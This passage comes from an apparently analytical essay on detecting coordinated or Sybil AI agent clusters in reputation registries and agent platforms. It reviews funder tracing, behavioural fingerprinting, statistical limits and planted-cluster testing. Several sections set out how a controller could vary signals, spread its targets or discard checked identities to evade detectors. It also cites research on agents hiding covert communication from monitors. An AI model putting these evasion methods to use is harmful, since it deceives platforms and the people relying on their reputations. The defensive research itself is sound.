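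In the reputation registry, a reviewer submits a score with up to two labels of its choice, such as "trust" or "uptime". It can withdraw the score but not erase it. The reviewer doesn't have to show it has ever dealt with the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings cite neither a payment nor a task. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the type agents use there. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running.

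To stop owners from rating their own agents, the registry rejects a rating of agent $a$ from address $c$ if $c$ is the address that owns $a$ or one that the owner has authorised to manage it. But this check only compares addresses. It doesn't establish what a newcomer wants to know, which is whether the rater and the agent have different principals ($\pi(c)\neq\pi(a)$). An owner can send a few cents to a new address and praise the agent from there.

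The designers of ERC-8004 expected this kind of abuse. Anyone requesting an average score from the registry must specify which reviewers to include, and the designers warn in the standard against including everyone. They leave the choice of trustworthy reviewers to outside reputation services, which Xiong and colleagues say do not yet exist.

### Grouping reviewers by their first funder

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing each reviewer's first funder:

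1. Draw an arrow from address X to reviewer Y if X was the first to fund Y.
2. Follow the arrows back to a root. If X funded Y and Y funded Z, then Y and Z both belong to X's group.
3. Merge groups across blockchains if the same address funded reviewers on more than one.
4. Ignore funders that are smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, and keep only ordinary accounts.

This flagged 73.5% of the 618 reviewers on Ethereum, 90.6% of the 3,073 on Base and 59.2% of the 76 on BSC. The BSC percentage amounts to only 45 addresses.

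A shared funder alone would not explain how some of the groups behave. On Ethereum, one account funded nine reviewers who wrote 90 ratings of three agents. Each reviewer rated all three agents, averaging more than three ratings per agent, and 89% of the scores were 100.

On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 reviewers to one party that had funded them through a smart contract. Each reviewer gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 did nothing afterwards. 56 also had the same number of earlier transactions. This is the study's strongest evidence of common control. The first-funder rule would have missed the group because it excludes smart contracts, so the researchers had to work out who had operated the contract.

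The largest group on BSC, twenty reviewers with the same funder, is harder to interpret. They wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain, and nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70. The reviewers are almost certainly connected, but a seller who wanted to promote an agent would be very unlikely to choose 70. They may be part of an automated rating service that uses several addresses, but even then their ratings would not be twenty independent opinions.

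### The problem of exchange wallets

The first-funder rule may put two strangers in one group if they withdraw money from the same exchange and later review agents. Excluding smart contracts doesn't solve this, since exchanges commonly pay customers from ordinary accounts. The study by Xiong and colleagues doesn't describe any step that removes exchange wallets, either in its main text or in its appendices. Merging groups across the three blockchains can make the problem worse, because an exchange may use the same address on each.

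Kumar and colleagues discarded the busiest network addresses. They also ignored accounts that posted from many addresses, since these were likely to overlap with other accounts by chance. A similar filter could drop any funder on a public list of exchange wallets. Xiong and colleagues already used official address lists to identify the platforms that register agents.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the true share of fake reviewers and $q$ the share of honest reviewers who got their first money from a wallet that also funded another reviewer. If the rule catches every fake, it flags a share

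$$F = s+(1-s)q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{F-q}{1-q}.$$

Nobody has measured $q$, but the table gives $s$ for three possible values.

| Honest reviewers with a shared funder ($q$) | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| A quarter | 65% | 46% | 87% |
| Half | 47% | 18% | 81% |

A large majority of Base's reviewers would still be fake even if half of the honest ones shared a funder. The results for Ethereum and BSC depend much more on $q$. The 18% for BSC is probably too low, because the group of twenty alone makes up 26% of that blockchain's reviewers. The rule also misses fakes whose owner funded each one from a different account, and any such fakes would make the true share higher than the estimate.

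The few ratings that cite a payment give another reason for caution. On Base, 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same proportion as for ratings without any evidence. A rule that separated cheats from real customers should flag paying reviewers less often. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the citations are worthless because nobody checks them and a reviewer can enter anything. But most of the citations point to genuine payments into an escrow account. The payments may be part of the deception, reviewers may have cited someone else's payments, or the rule may be flagging real customers. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

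*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for deciding which agents may receive payments, uses the same percentages but describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". This fits the evidence better than the original abstract's claim that they "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

### What is left after removing the flagged ratings

Xiong and colleagues recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers. This left 15.8% of rated agents with no ratings on Ethereum, compared with 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base. On BSC and Base, then, most rated agents got all their ratings from reviewers who share a funder with someone else. If many of those reviewers are honest customers of an exchange, the filter would also erase many genuine reputations.

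For agents that kept some ratings, the effect on the score varied:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Had at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Had only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the other agents they affected | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

Only Ethereum looks like a market in which sellers buy praise. There, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents that had a valid file and offered a service. Among those agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points. On BSC, the flagged ratings mostly lowered scores. On Base, they barely changed the median and covered nearly all rated agents, including 98.5% of those without a descriptive file. A seller would gain little from praising thousands of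 empty entries. Xiong and colleagues think that automated programs were working through the registry agent by agent. Such programs make reputations meaningless even if no one intends to cheat.

The main recommendation is to limit how much each principal, rather than each address, can influence a score. The registry would offer a standard filter that groups reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, and would cap each group's contribution to a score. The ban on rating one's own agent would extend to every address in the owner's funding group. Other suggestions are to replace the average with a median and to limit how often one reviewer's ratings count, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

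Unless exchange wallets are excluded, these rules would hurt honest users, because all the customers of one exchange would share a single cap, and an owner who bought currency there could not receive a rating from any other customer. Verified identities avoid this problem, but most reviewers would first need an issuer. Until then, a registry could look more closely at reviewers who share a funder and apply the cap only where their behaviour also matches, as that of the 80 reviewers on Base did.

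## When agents of different principals behave alike

Behavioural detection relies on a short argument:

1. Identities under one controller behave alike.
2. Identities with different controllers rarely do.
3. So two identities that closely resemble each other probably have the same controller.

The second premise is fairly safe for people, since strangers tend to keep different hours and write differently. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), a study of social media campaigns, notes, though, that people sometimes behave alike without coordinating. Among agents, this could be routine. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on its model, its harness and their settings, and thousands of people who have never met can install the same setup and keep the defaults.

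### One setup with many owners

OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes between an agent's sessions, or an hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), agents on Moltbook also regularly download the same checklist from its server and work through the steps, such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The version quoted in the paper sets the interval at 30 minutes, but other accounts put it at four hours.

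When Moltbook edits its instructions to agents, agents with unrelated owners change their behaviour together. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to identify six changes in 40 days, and traced three large swings in activity to them. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February. A week later, agents were writing up to 148,897 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments. In March, a redesign of the checklist halved the number of posts. Software that looked for accounts switching from comments to posts at the same time could have flagged thousands of agents with unrelated owners. Shared links would also have been poor evidence of a common owner, since over 80% of them led to Moltbook's own pages.

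In theory, two unrelated agents can match perfectly just because they post at the same interval. Suppose both wake every 30 minutes and post each time. If each half-hour is divided into three ten-minute windows, each agent always posts in the same window, and there is a one-in-three chance that both use the same one. If they do, their Jaccard similarity is 1 for as long as both keep running.

Real agents have posted much less regularly. Zhang and colleagues found only 160 pairs on Moltbook with a similarity above 0.5. If just 5% of their 27,270 agents had posted exactly every four hours, about 39,000 pairs would have shared a window by chance. One likely reason is that agents don't post on every visit. Two agents that visit at the same times but each post on a random half of their visits have an expected similarity of about a third.

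Timing also varied a lot in other studies. Li measured the gaps between posts for 9,838 authors and found that most leaned towards irregular timing. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites Eziz's finding that the four-hour schedule did not show up reliably in posting times. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) compared the daily rhythms of 20 very active agents and found an average similarity of 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rhythms. However, the busiest agents may be a poor guide to the agents of ordinary owners who keep the defaults. One of the busiest agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no half-hourly timer would produce.

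Agents that share a model can make similar choices even when their timing differs. For *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked models to choose a colour of the rainbow, 20 times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time. Two unrelated principals' agents would therefore probably give the same answer if both ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, and might do so even if one ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

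### What a match is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much such resemblance weakens the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{different})}.$$

Here "same" means that a pair has one controller. The prior odds are 1 to 50,000, as in the earlier example of 10,000 agents. If every pair with one controller matches, which is a generous assumption, and only 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs does, a match multiplies the odds by 10,000. This raises them to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

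Now suppose that 5% of agents use one default setup and all resemble one another. The chance that two random agents both belong to this group is $0.05^2$, or 1 in 400, so at least 1 in 400 unrelated pairs matches. A match therefore multiplies the odds that a pair is related by at most 400, raising them to no more than 1 to 125, a probability of about 0.8%.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it because the share is squared. If 20% of agents used the default, at least 1 unrelated pair in 25 would match, and the probability that a matching pair shared a principal would be about 0.05%. Several popular setups can have the same effect as one very popular one. If ten setups each had 10% of the agents, 1 pair in 10 would share a setup.

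Watching the agents for longer tends to eliminate coincidental matches, but not matches caused by the agents' defaults.

### What fingerprints identify

Researchers have shown in several settings that an agent's behaviour can reveal its model or harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script in the web pages recorded each click, scroll and keypress with its time, and a classifier guessed the model from these records. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged about 75% over all models and tasks, compared with 7% for random guessing. The 96% in the paper's abstract is for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks. The classifier also needed many recorded events, averaging 27% after ten and 72% after a hundred.

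These fingerprints depended on both the model and the harness. In a test with six models, classifiers scored 80% to 83% on the harness they had trained on, but 10% to 21% on a different harness, which is about what guessing would give. Classifiers trained on both harnesses scored 74% to 81%.

A coding agent's working habits reveal which model it runs on. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these habits to check whether a remote service supplies the model it advertises. The method gives agents three pairs of small programming tasks, including one in which a test fails temporarily, and records how they respond. On a simple bug, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and finished, Kimi K2.7 read the file again first, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. The method picked the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. But the tester must set the agent's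 tasks and see everything it does, which a marketplace can't do with a visitor's agent.

Defenders against cyberattacks see much less. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offered attacking agents fake credentials. To get them, an agent had to name its model and write documents such as a risk assessment. On the two decoys that collected both the model name and the writing, the combined evidence identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. Most of the success came from agents naming their model, since the writing alone identified the right one in only 36% to 54% of runs.

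Another decoy identified the harness from how it handled awkward situations. For example, some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so the agent tries to log in with a shortened one. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply. The decoy identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

Yan and colleagues needed the least evidence. They replaced the usual CAPTCHA with multiple-choice questions like the one about colours, and identified the right model out of 25 with 99% accuracy from ten answers. In a further test with seven models in four agent programs, accuracy was 99.7% after 30 answers, so the method can work across agent programs.

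None of these methods identifies the principal. Pasquini and colleagues state that they want to identify what is carrying out an attack, not who is behind it. Even a perfect fingerprint would show only that two agents run on the same model, $\mu(i)=\mu(j)$.

Different fingerprints don't show that agents have different controllers, either. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents with the same controller on Moltbook for a week. One agent averaged 9 words per contribution and another averaged 261. The first premise of behavioural detection therefore also has exceptions.

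### Comparing agents within one setup

A fingerprint is still useful to a detector because it shows which agents to compare. The platform first sorts agents by setup, using what their owners declare or a test like the multiple-choice questions. Within each setup, it measures how often agents of different principals resemble each other. It then flags only pairs that are more alike than their shared setup explains.

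For example, suppose that among 10,000 agents, 1,000 pairs share a controller and 500 agents use the default setup. Suppose also that each controller uses one setup for all its agents, and that 5% of those pairs use the default.

| Pairs | Linked pairs | Unrelated pairs that match | Probability that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents on the default | 50 | 124,700 | 0.04% |
| All other pairs | 950 | About 5,000 | 16% |
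| All pairs together | 1,000 | About 129,700 | 0.8% |

The low figure for all pairs together comes almost entirely from the default group. Once the platform sets that group aside, a match among the remaining pairs is nearly as informative as before. Within the group, every pair matches, so a match is uninformative and the platform needs other signals. The best candidates are choices each owner makes.

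The study by Wilson and colleagues suggests that such signals exist. Among five agents running the same model and differing only in their personality file, average contribution length ranged from 9 to 261 words. Among five agents with the default personality but different models, it ranged only from 92 to 216. The personality file also changed how often agents disagreed with others by a factor of ten. But each of the thirteen agents had its own configuration, so the experiment can't show how much two agents with identical settings differ, which is the most important figure for detection.

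Owners may also leave traces in their agents' behavior without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and found that agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users. This statistical tendency may be too weak to identify a particular agent's owner, but it does suggest that agents with the same owner have something in common beyond their software.

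Suppose a signal of this kind matches in all 50 linked pairs on the default setup but in only 1 unrelated pair in 10,000. It would produce about 12 false matches, so a match would be right 80% of the time. That is much better than the original 17%, because two agents on the same setup are more likely to have a common controller in the first place.

Comparing records from a week apart removes the effect of a constant timetable, but not the effect of an edit to Moltbook's checklist, which changes all the default agents in the same week. A fair comparison therefore also needs other agents with the same checklist, to measure how large that effect is.

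*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) describes how easily a faulty comparison can produce a convincing result. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that called themselves OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together more often than chance would explain. The first version of the test collected pairs of nearby edits, kept only those by different agents, and then shuffled the agents' names to simulate chance. Because of that filter, all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, a share no shuffle could exceed, so the test reported a chance probability of 0.0005. When Murtuza included all nearby edits, the result reversed, and edits by the same agent clustered together.

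A platform would make a similar mistake if it chose its "unrelated" pairs by discarding any that looked alike. It would then find that unrelated agents almost never match by chance, and every match would seem significant. The platform needs other evidence that the agents are unrelated, such as credentials from different verified companies. Agents with such credentials may not be typical, though, because companies probably customise their agents more than people at home do.

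It is hard to collect enough unrelated agents to measure how often they match by chance. To measure a chance rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%, the platform needs roughly 100 chance matches, and therefore about a million pairs, which takes at least 1,415 unrelated agents per setup. With 15 models and four harnesses there are 60 setups, which would require about 85,000 agents. Only about 56,000 agents posted or commented on Moltbook in its first two weeks.

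To recognise the setups, Wang and colleagues built a reference for each model on each harness from 90 task executions, or 6,480 for all 72 combinations. They could have saved some of this work, since nine reference samples per combination gave 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for fifteen. But every new model or version of a harness may need a fresh reference. When the references left out some models, the method assigned 12% to 15% of the samples from those models to a known one. A platform that made the same error would compare the misassigned agents with the wrong group.

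References from one site may not work on another. The classifiers that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on Wikipedia scored only 30% on Amazon. A small marketplace may therefore never have enough data for its rarer setups. It would do better to leave those agents alone than to judge them by the chance rate for all agents combined.

### Merging unrelated owners by mistake

If a platform treats the 500 default agents as one cluster when they have 500 different owners, those owners together lose 499 of their 500 votes. Many of the owners will lack the skill or time to customise an agent, so the error takes influence from the least technical users.

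In a reputation system, wrongly attributing agents to a single principal can also harm others. Suppose most of a bakery's customers use the same popular shopping assistant. If the review site treats their agents as belonging to one person, it counts fifty honest recommendations as one. If the bakery's own agent uses the same assistant, the site may mistake the recommendations for self-praise and count none of them. And if one customer's agent commits fraud, a ban on the supposed controller shuts out the other customers too.

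How certain a platform should be before it acts depends on these costs. If wrongly merging two parties does harm $L_f$ and failing to merge a real pair does harm $L_m$, merging is worthwhile only when the probability $p$ of a common controller satisfies

$$p > \frac{L_f}{L_f+L_m}.$$

If a false merger is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the platform should merge two agents only when the probability $p$ that they share a controller is above 90%. Both the 17% and the 0.8% are far below that. In a vote, the platform could instead count the pair as $2-p$ parties, the expected number of controllers. At 17%, the pair's weight would fall from 2 to 1.83. A ban can't be scaled to $p$ in this way, so it needs stronger evidence.

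*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of fingerprinting and watermarking, notes that conclusions from similarity are generally probabilistic and that a verifier must control both false matches and misses. An owner therefore needs a way to challenge a merger. To do so, they must know that it happened, which other identities it involved and what kind of evidence the platform used. An owner told only that their votes "showed signs of coordination" has no specific evidence to rebut.

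The hard part is proving that somebody else controls the other agent. If both owners hold credentials from an issuer that gives each person only one, tracing the agents to different credentials is good evidence that their owners are different people. But many of these agents will have no credentials.

The company that hosts the model could sometimes help with an appeal. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing a harmful agent by asking model companies to search their records from a narrow period for a distinctive marker that appeared in an exchange with it. The same search could show whether two agents ran on one customer's account. A shared account would support the merger, while separate accounts would be weaker evidence against it, since one person can open two. The search requires the company's cooperation, and it can't help owners who run a model on their own computers.

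Owners can sometimes contest a merger without revealing who they are, by challenging the inference that similar agents share a controller. The reviewer could start a new agent on the same default setup and record its behaviour for a few days, which takes little effort. If the new agent resembles the two merged agents as much as they resemble each other, their similarity is no evidence of a common controller. The platform should then also recheck every other merger based on the same resemblance, since most of the people affected will never have appealed.

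Some appeals will come too late to change the outcome. A platform that suspects a cluster during a vote could publish the tally both with and without merging the cluster. If the winner is the same either way, the platform can settle the appeals afterwards. Otherwise, it should hear them before declaring a result.

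## What happens when an adversary varies the patterns

Unrelated agents can look alike because they run the same software. An attacker can also make agents in one cluster look unrelated, for instance by giving each a different model, schedule and style. How well this works depends on how closely the agents behave like independent ones, and on what the attacker has to give up to make them do so.

### The statistical limit

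A detector works from a record of what a group of identities did, such as their times, targets and payments. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of such records when the identities are independent, and $Q$ the distribution when one controller runs them all. Any test amounts to choosing a set $A$ of records that count as suspicious. Its false-alarm rate is $\alpha = P(A)$ and its miss rate is $\beta = 1-Q(A)$. The *total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set:

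$$TV(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Adding the two error rates gives

$$\alpha+\beta = 1-\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big) \ \ge\ 1-TV(P,Q).$$

If the distance is 1, a perfect test exists. If it is 0, a test that flags 5% of independent groups also flags 5% of clusters, so it does no better than picking groups at random. The bound holds for every possible test of the same records, so better software can't improve on it.

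For a small example, suppose the software records only how many targets two agents have in common.

| Targets in common | Independent pair | Pair with one controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| One | 8% | 25% |
| Two or more | 2% | 15% |

The distance is half of $0.30+0.17+0.13$, or 0.30, so the false alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 70%. Flagging every pair with a common target achieves this minimum, with 10% false alarms and 60% misses. Flagging only pairs with two or more common targets gives 2% false alarms and 85% misses. The total is higher, at 87%, but a platform with millions of unrelated pairs might still prefer this test because it raises fewer false alarms.

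The distributions describe the whole group at once, so it isn't enough for each agent to look normal by itself. Suppose two agents each choose between two suppliers and pick each supplier half the time. Each agent looks normal separately, but if a controller makes them always pick the same supplier, only two of the four possible combinations occur, and the distance is 0.5.

The distance also grows as the platform watches for longer. If each day's record is independent of the others, the distance over $n$ days is at most $n$ times the distance for one day. With a daily distance of 0.01, a platform needs at least 90 days to bring the sum of its error rates down to 10%, and it may need far more. An attacker who replaces their identities every month would prevent the test from reaching that accuracy, but would lose the reputation each identity had built up.

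### What the cluster has to share

A cluster that behaved exactly like independent agents would be of little use to its controller, because independent agents don't all promote the same seller. The cluster's common goal has to show up somewhere in the record, most directly in its targets.

Suppose 10,000 agents each endorse 20 of 5,000 targets, chosen at random. Two independent agents then have $20\times20/5{,}000=0.08$ targets in common on average.

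| Targets in common | Chance for an independent pair | Expected pairs on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 13 | 3.9 million |
| At least 2 | 1 in 360 | 138,000 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 17,000 | 3,000 |
| At least 5 | 1 in 110 million | 0.4 |

One common target is therefore almost no evidence, while five are very strong evidence.

Suppose a seller of endorsements promises 20 to each of 100 customers. It could deliver them with 100 identities that make 20 endorsements each. Each customer's 20 endorsers form 190 pairs, and each pair has that customer as a common target. The 100 customers therefore create 19,000 common targets across only 4,950 possible pairs of identities, an average of 3.8 per pair, so most of the cluster would stand out.

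To hide by bringing the average down to 0.08, the seller would need about 690 identities. At the earlier assumed price of $30 per root credential, the same 2,000 endorsements would then cost it $20,700 instead of $3,000. With only 100 identities, it could keep the average that low only by serving two customers instead of 100.

Popular targets attract real endorsements from many agents, so a cluster is harder to detect when it promotes something that is already popular and presumably needs the help least.

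However, pairwise tests can miss fake identities that coordinate on only one target. Suppose 300 identities all endorse the same target and otherwise behave independently. They form 44,850 pairs with a common target, which are hard to pick out from the 3.9 million pairs that share one by chance. The platform could also check how many endorsements each target has. This one has about 340, compared with an average of 40, but a genuinely popular target may have just as many, and the total doesn't show which 300 are fake. The platform would need other evidence, such as when the endorsers joined.

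A vote on a single question gives an attacker this advantage because each identity needs to act only once. But the attacker then can't spread the cost over many jobs. Renting 300 roots for one decision would cost $9,000, which may be cheap if the vote decides a million-euro budget.

### Which signals are expensive to vary

The following ranking is approximate and runs from cheap to expensive.

| Signal | What the controller gives up by varying it |
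|---|---|
| Names and wording | Almost nothing, because a language model can rewrite them |
| Activity times | Speed, which matters when there is a deadline |
| Network addresses and first funders | A small cost per identity |
| Connection software | Engineering work |
| Age and history | Months of waiting and ordinary activity |
| Root credentials | The price of another root |
| Payments to honest parties | The amount paid, less the value of what it buys |
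| Common targets | Influence |

Wording was a weak signal even before language models. Raszewski and De Kock cite a 2012 study by Brennan and others, which found that people who disguise their writing style easily evade common measures of authorship. The first funder of an address is not a much better signal, since an owner can fund each new address from a different source.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ranks signals for web-browsing agents by how much effort an adversary needs to change them. It rates changing timing and request headers as moderately hard, and imitating fine-grained human behaviour as harder. Changing how the browser sets up an encrypted connection ranks as the hardest, because it means rewriting part of the browser. Varying one signal can also create a mismatch with another, which is itself a clue. The ranking is based on reasoning about the attacker's work, and the paper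 leaves testing it to future research.

The platform needs signals that are both hard to vary and different between unrelated principals. A signal that is only hard to vary may not indicate a common controller, since unrelated principals may use the same browser software. Long histories and payments to honest parties meet both conditions better than software signals do.

### Tests against campaigns written by language models

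Few studies have tested coordination detectors against agents that vary their behaviour, and even fewer against attackers that react to the detector. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that current browsing agents do not try to evade detection by default, so the high accuracy of today's fingerprints is weak evidence of how well they would detect agents that try to evade them. The only evidence from live agent platforms is the unconfirmed change in rhythm of the four prolific Moltbook accounts.

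*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) points out that detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, but AI agents can vary their tone and content while pursuing the same goal.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran the most informative test so far in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, mostly about politics and the wars in the Middle East. They then added fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to copies of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day, plus, in most campaigns, four that pushed the campaign's message. Because the researchers had written the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign.

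They tried five detectors. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give.

| What the detector compares | Where it works | AUC | Where it struggles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts with the same link | 1.00 | Posts without links | About 0.5 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
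| Similar words | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three detectors failed against changes that took the campaign almost no effort. Comparing meanings was much more robust, because a campaign still has to convey its message whatever words or language it uses. It worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

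This last detector had serious trouble only with the quieter campaigns. In the harder of the two, despite an AUC of 0.87, an average of only 0.3 of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. In the easier one, one of the ten did. An analyst who investigated the top of the list would therefore have spent nearly all their time on channels outside the campaign. To stay hidden, the campaign published only a quarter as many posts, which fits the trade-off between hiding and influence.

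Lowering the threshold would catch more quiet campaigns but also flag more genuine channels. To find 80% of the hardest campaign's channels, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones. It flagged about 30% of the channels in one political group, 2% in another and none in a third. Some groups were very small, so the percentages are rough, but the differences make sense because channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another more than independent reporters do.

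Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulation where a language model generated the behavior of 100 of the genuine channels. All five detectors failed in this setting. The meaning-based detector scored between 0.57 and 0.61, and when set to find 80% of the fake channels, it also flagged more than half of the genuine ones. The typical simulated channel resembled the others about 40 times as much as its real counterpart did, so the campaigns no longer stood out.

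This result is worrying for agent platforms, where language models write nearly everything. But one model wrote all the simulated posts, both honest and fake, and the fake channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first test. Posts should vary more on a platform whose members use many models, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment on one.

The simulation also produced a different kind of false alarm. When genuine channels could read the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its claims in their own words. In each run with reworded posts, 15 channels did so, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. Something similar could happen on a review site if honest agents read false praise for D and pass it on. Their endorsements would be poor evidence about D, but their owners would not be part of the cluster.

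*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method compresses the transaction histories of two accounts together. If both accounts follow the same script, the combined file is unusually small. The researchers disguised known Sybil accounts by shifting the timing of transactions, adding ordinary-looking ones and swapping neighbours. Even at the highest noise level, 50%, the method recognised 98.1% of the Sybils.

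However, this noise was random rather than based on real evasion. It left much of the script intact, so the figure doesn't show what would happen if each account followed a different script. High recall also doesn't show how many innocent accounts the method would flag.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) uses an adversary that keeps adapting and describes a rate of hidden communication below which outside detection is no better than chance.

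### Secret signals, delayed bans and planted clusters

A platform can make adaptation harder by keeping its signals secret, since an attacker can't deliberately match a pattern it doesn't know the platform measures. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) observes that many reputation systems depend on secret algorithms, and compares the field to cryptography before it had a formal theory. The signals tend to leak, because every ban gives the attacker some information about the rule. Secrecy also makes it harder for innocent owners to appeal.

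Tracing is safer when it relies on a secret that changes every time than when it relies on a secret rule. In the tracing method of *Who Owns This Agent?*, the investigator plants randomly chosen markers for the model company to find in its records. The attacker may know the whole method, but not which markers the investigator chose. It can try to remove them by rewriting everything the agent reads, but this makes the agent less capable because it needs the same text to do its job.

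Delaying bans is another way to reveal less. Suppose attackers must see ten rounds of bans before they work out a rule. The rule stays useful for ten days if the platform bans accounts daily and ten months if it bans them monthly, but monthly bans let a typical cluster operate for an extra two weeks. That might be acceptable for lamp reviews, but not for a vote that closes tomorrow. The platform could ignore suspicious endorsements immediately and ban the accounts later, although a seller who watches its public score may notice that the endorsements had no effect.

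The platform can also delay the result instead of the ban. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes that claims about how widely a rule has been adopted should count only after a waiting period in which the public can object. It also proposes capping the share of any single participant or cluster, but applying the cluster cap requires first working out which participants form a cluster.

Even with secrecy and delay, the platform needs to check whether its detector still works. It can keep planting clusters of its own, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 35 of 50, its true recall for clusters of that kind is probably between 56% and 81%. Repeating the test at several levels of activity shows how much influence a cluster can have before the detector usually catches it, which is more useful than a single accuracy figure.

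The platform should put the planted clusters into a copy of real records, so that their votes don't affect anyone. A simulated background is unsuitable because its honest members may be far too similar, as *TeleTwin* shows. The platform should also add each new kind of cluster that an investigation uncovers.

### Asking suspicious agents to prove their principal

Most of the harm from a false alarm comes from what the platform does next. The platform can ask each suspicious agent for a context tag instead of banning or merging the agents. The tags show whether the agents have the same root without naming their principal, so the platform can act on much weaker evidence.

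Under the earlier rule, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a common controller exceeds $L_f/(L_f+L_m)$. If wrongly asking for a tag does a hundredth of the harm of missing a real pair, the threshold is $1/101$, or about 1%. The match that gave a probability of 17% would justify asking for tags, although it was far too weak to justify a merger. The match that gave 0.8% would be just below the threshold.

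The platform can confidently count two agents that show the same tag as one party. Agents with different tags may still share a controller, if that controller rented a second root. But to clear 100 suspicious identities, a controller now needs 100 roots, which cost $3,000 at the assumed price. An agent that shows no tag can join the agents without credentials, which share a fixed total weight.

The platform can also ask randomly chosen agents for a tag. Suppose it asks 2% of agents, and a cluster of 100 identities has only one root. There is about a 60% chance that it asks at least two members of the cluster, which would show the same tag. For a cluster of four, the chance is only 0.2%. Random checks can therefore expose a large cluster even if its metadata is indistinguishable from that of independent agents. The statistical limit applies to a given set of records, and a tag adds new evidence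 that the controller can't vary without obtaining another root.

The controller could avoid showing the same tag twice by abandoning each identity the platform asks about. It would then lose about two of its 100 identities in each round of checks. This loss matters little if new identities are free and carry the same weight as old ones, but much more if identities take months to earn a reputation.

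These checks are hardest on people who can't get a credential. They may also be uneven, since a detector like the one in *TeleTwin* would send most of its requests to a few communities. A platform could offset this by checking more agents at random and fewer on suspicion. A rival might also try to make honest agents look coordinated by copying their choices. If the only consequence is a request for a tag, the owners of those agents who have one can clear themselves in seconds.

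### Limiting the damage without finding the cluster

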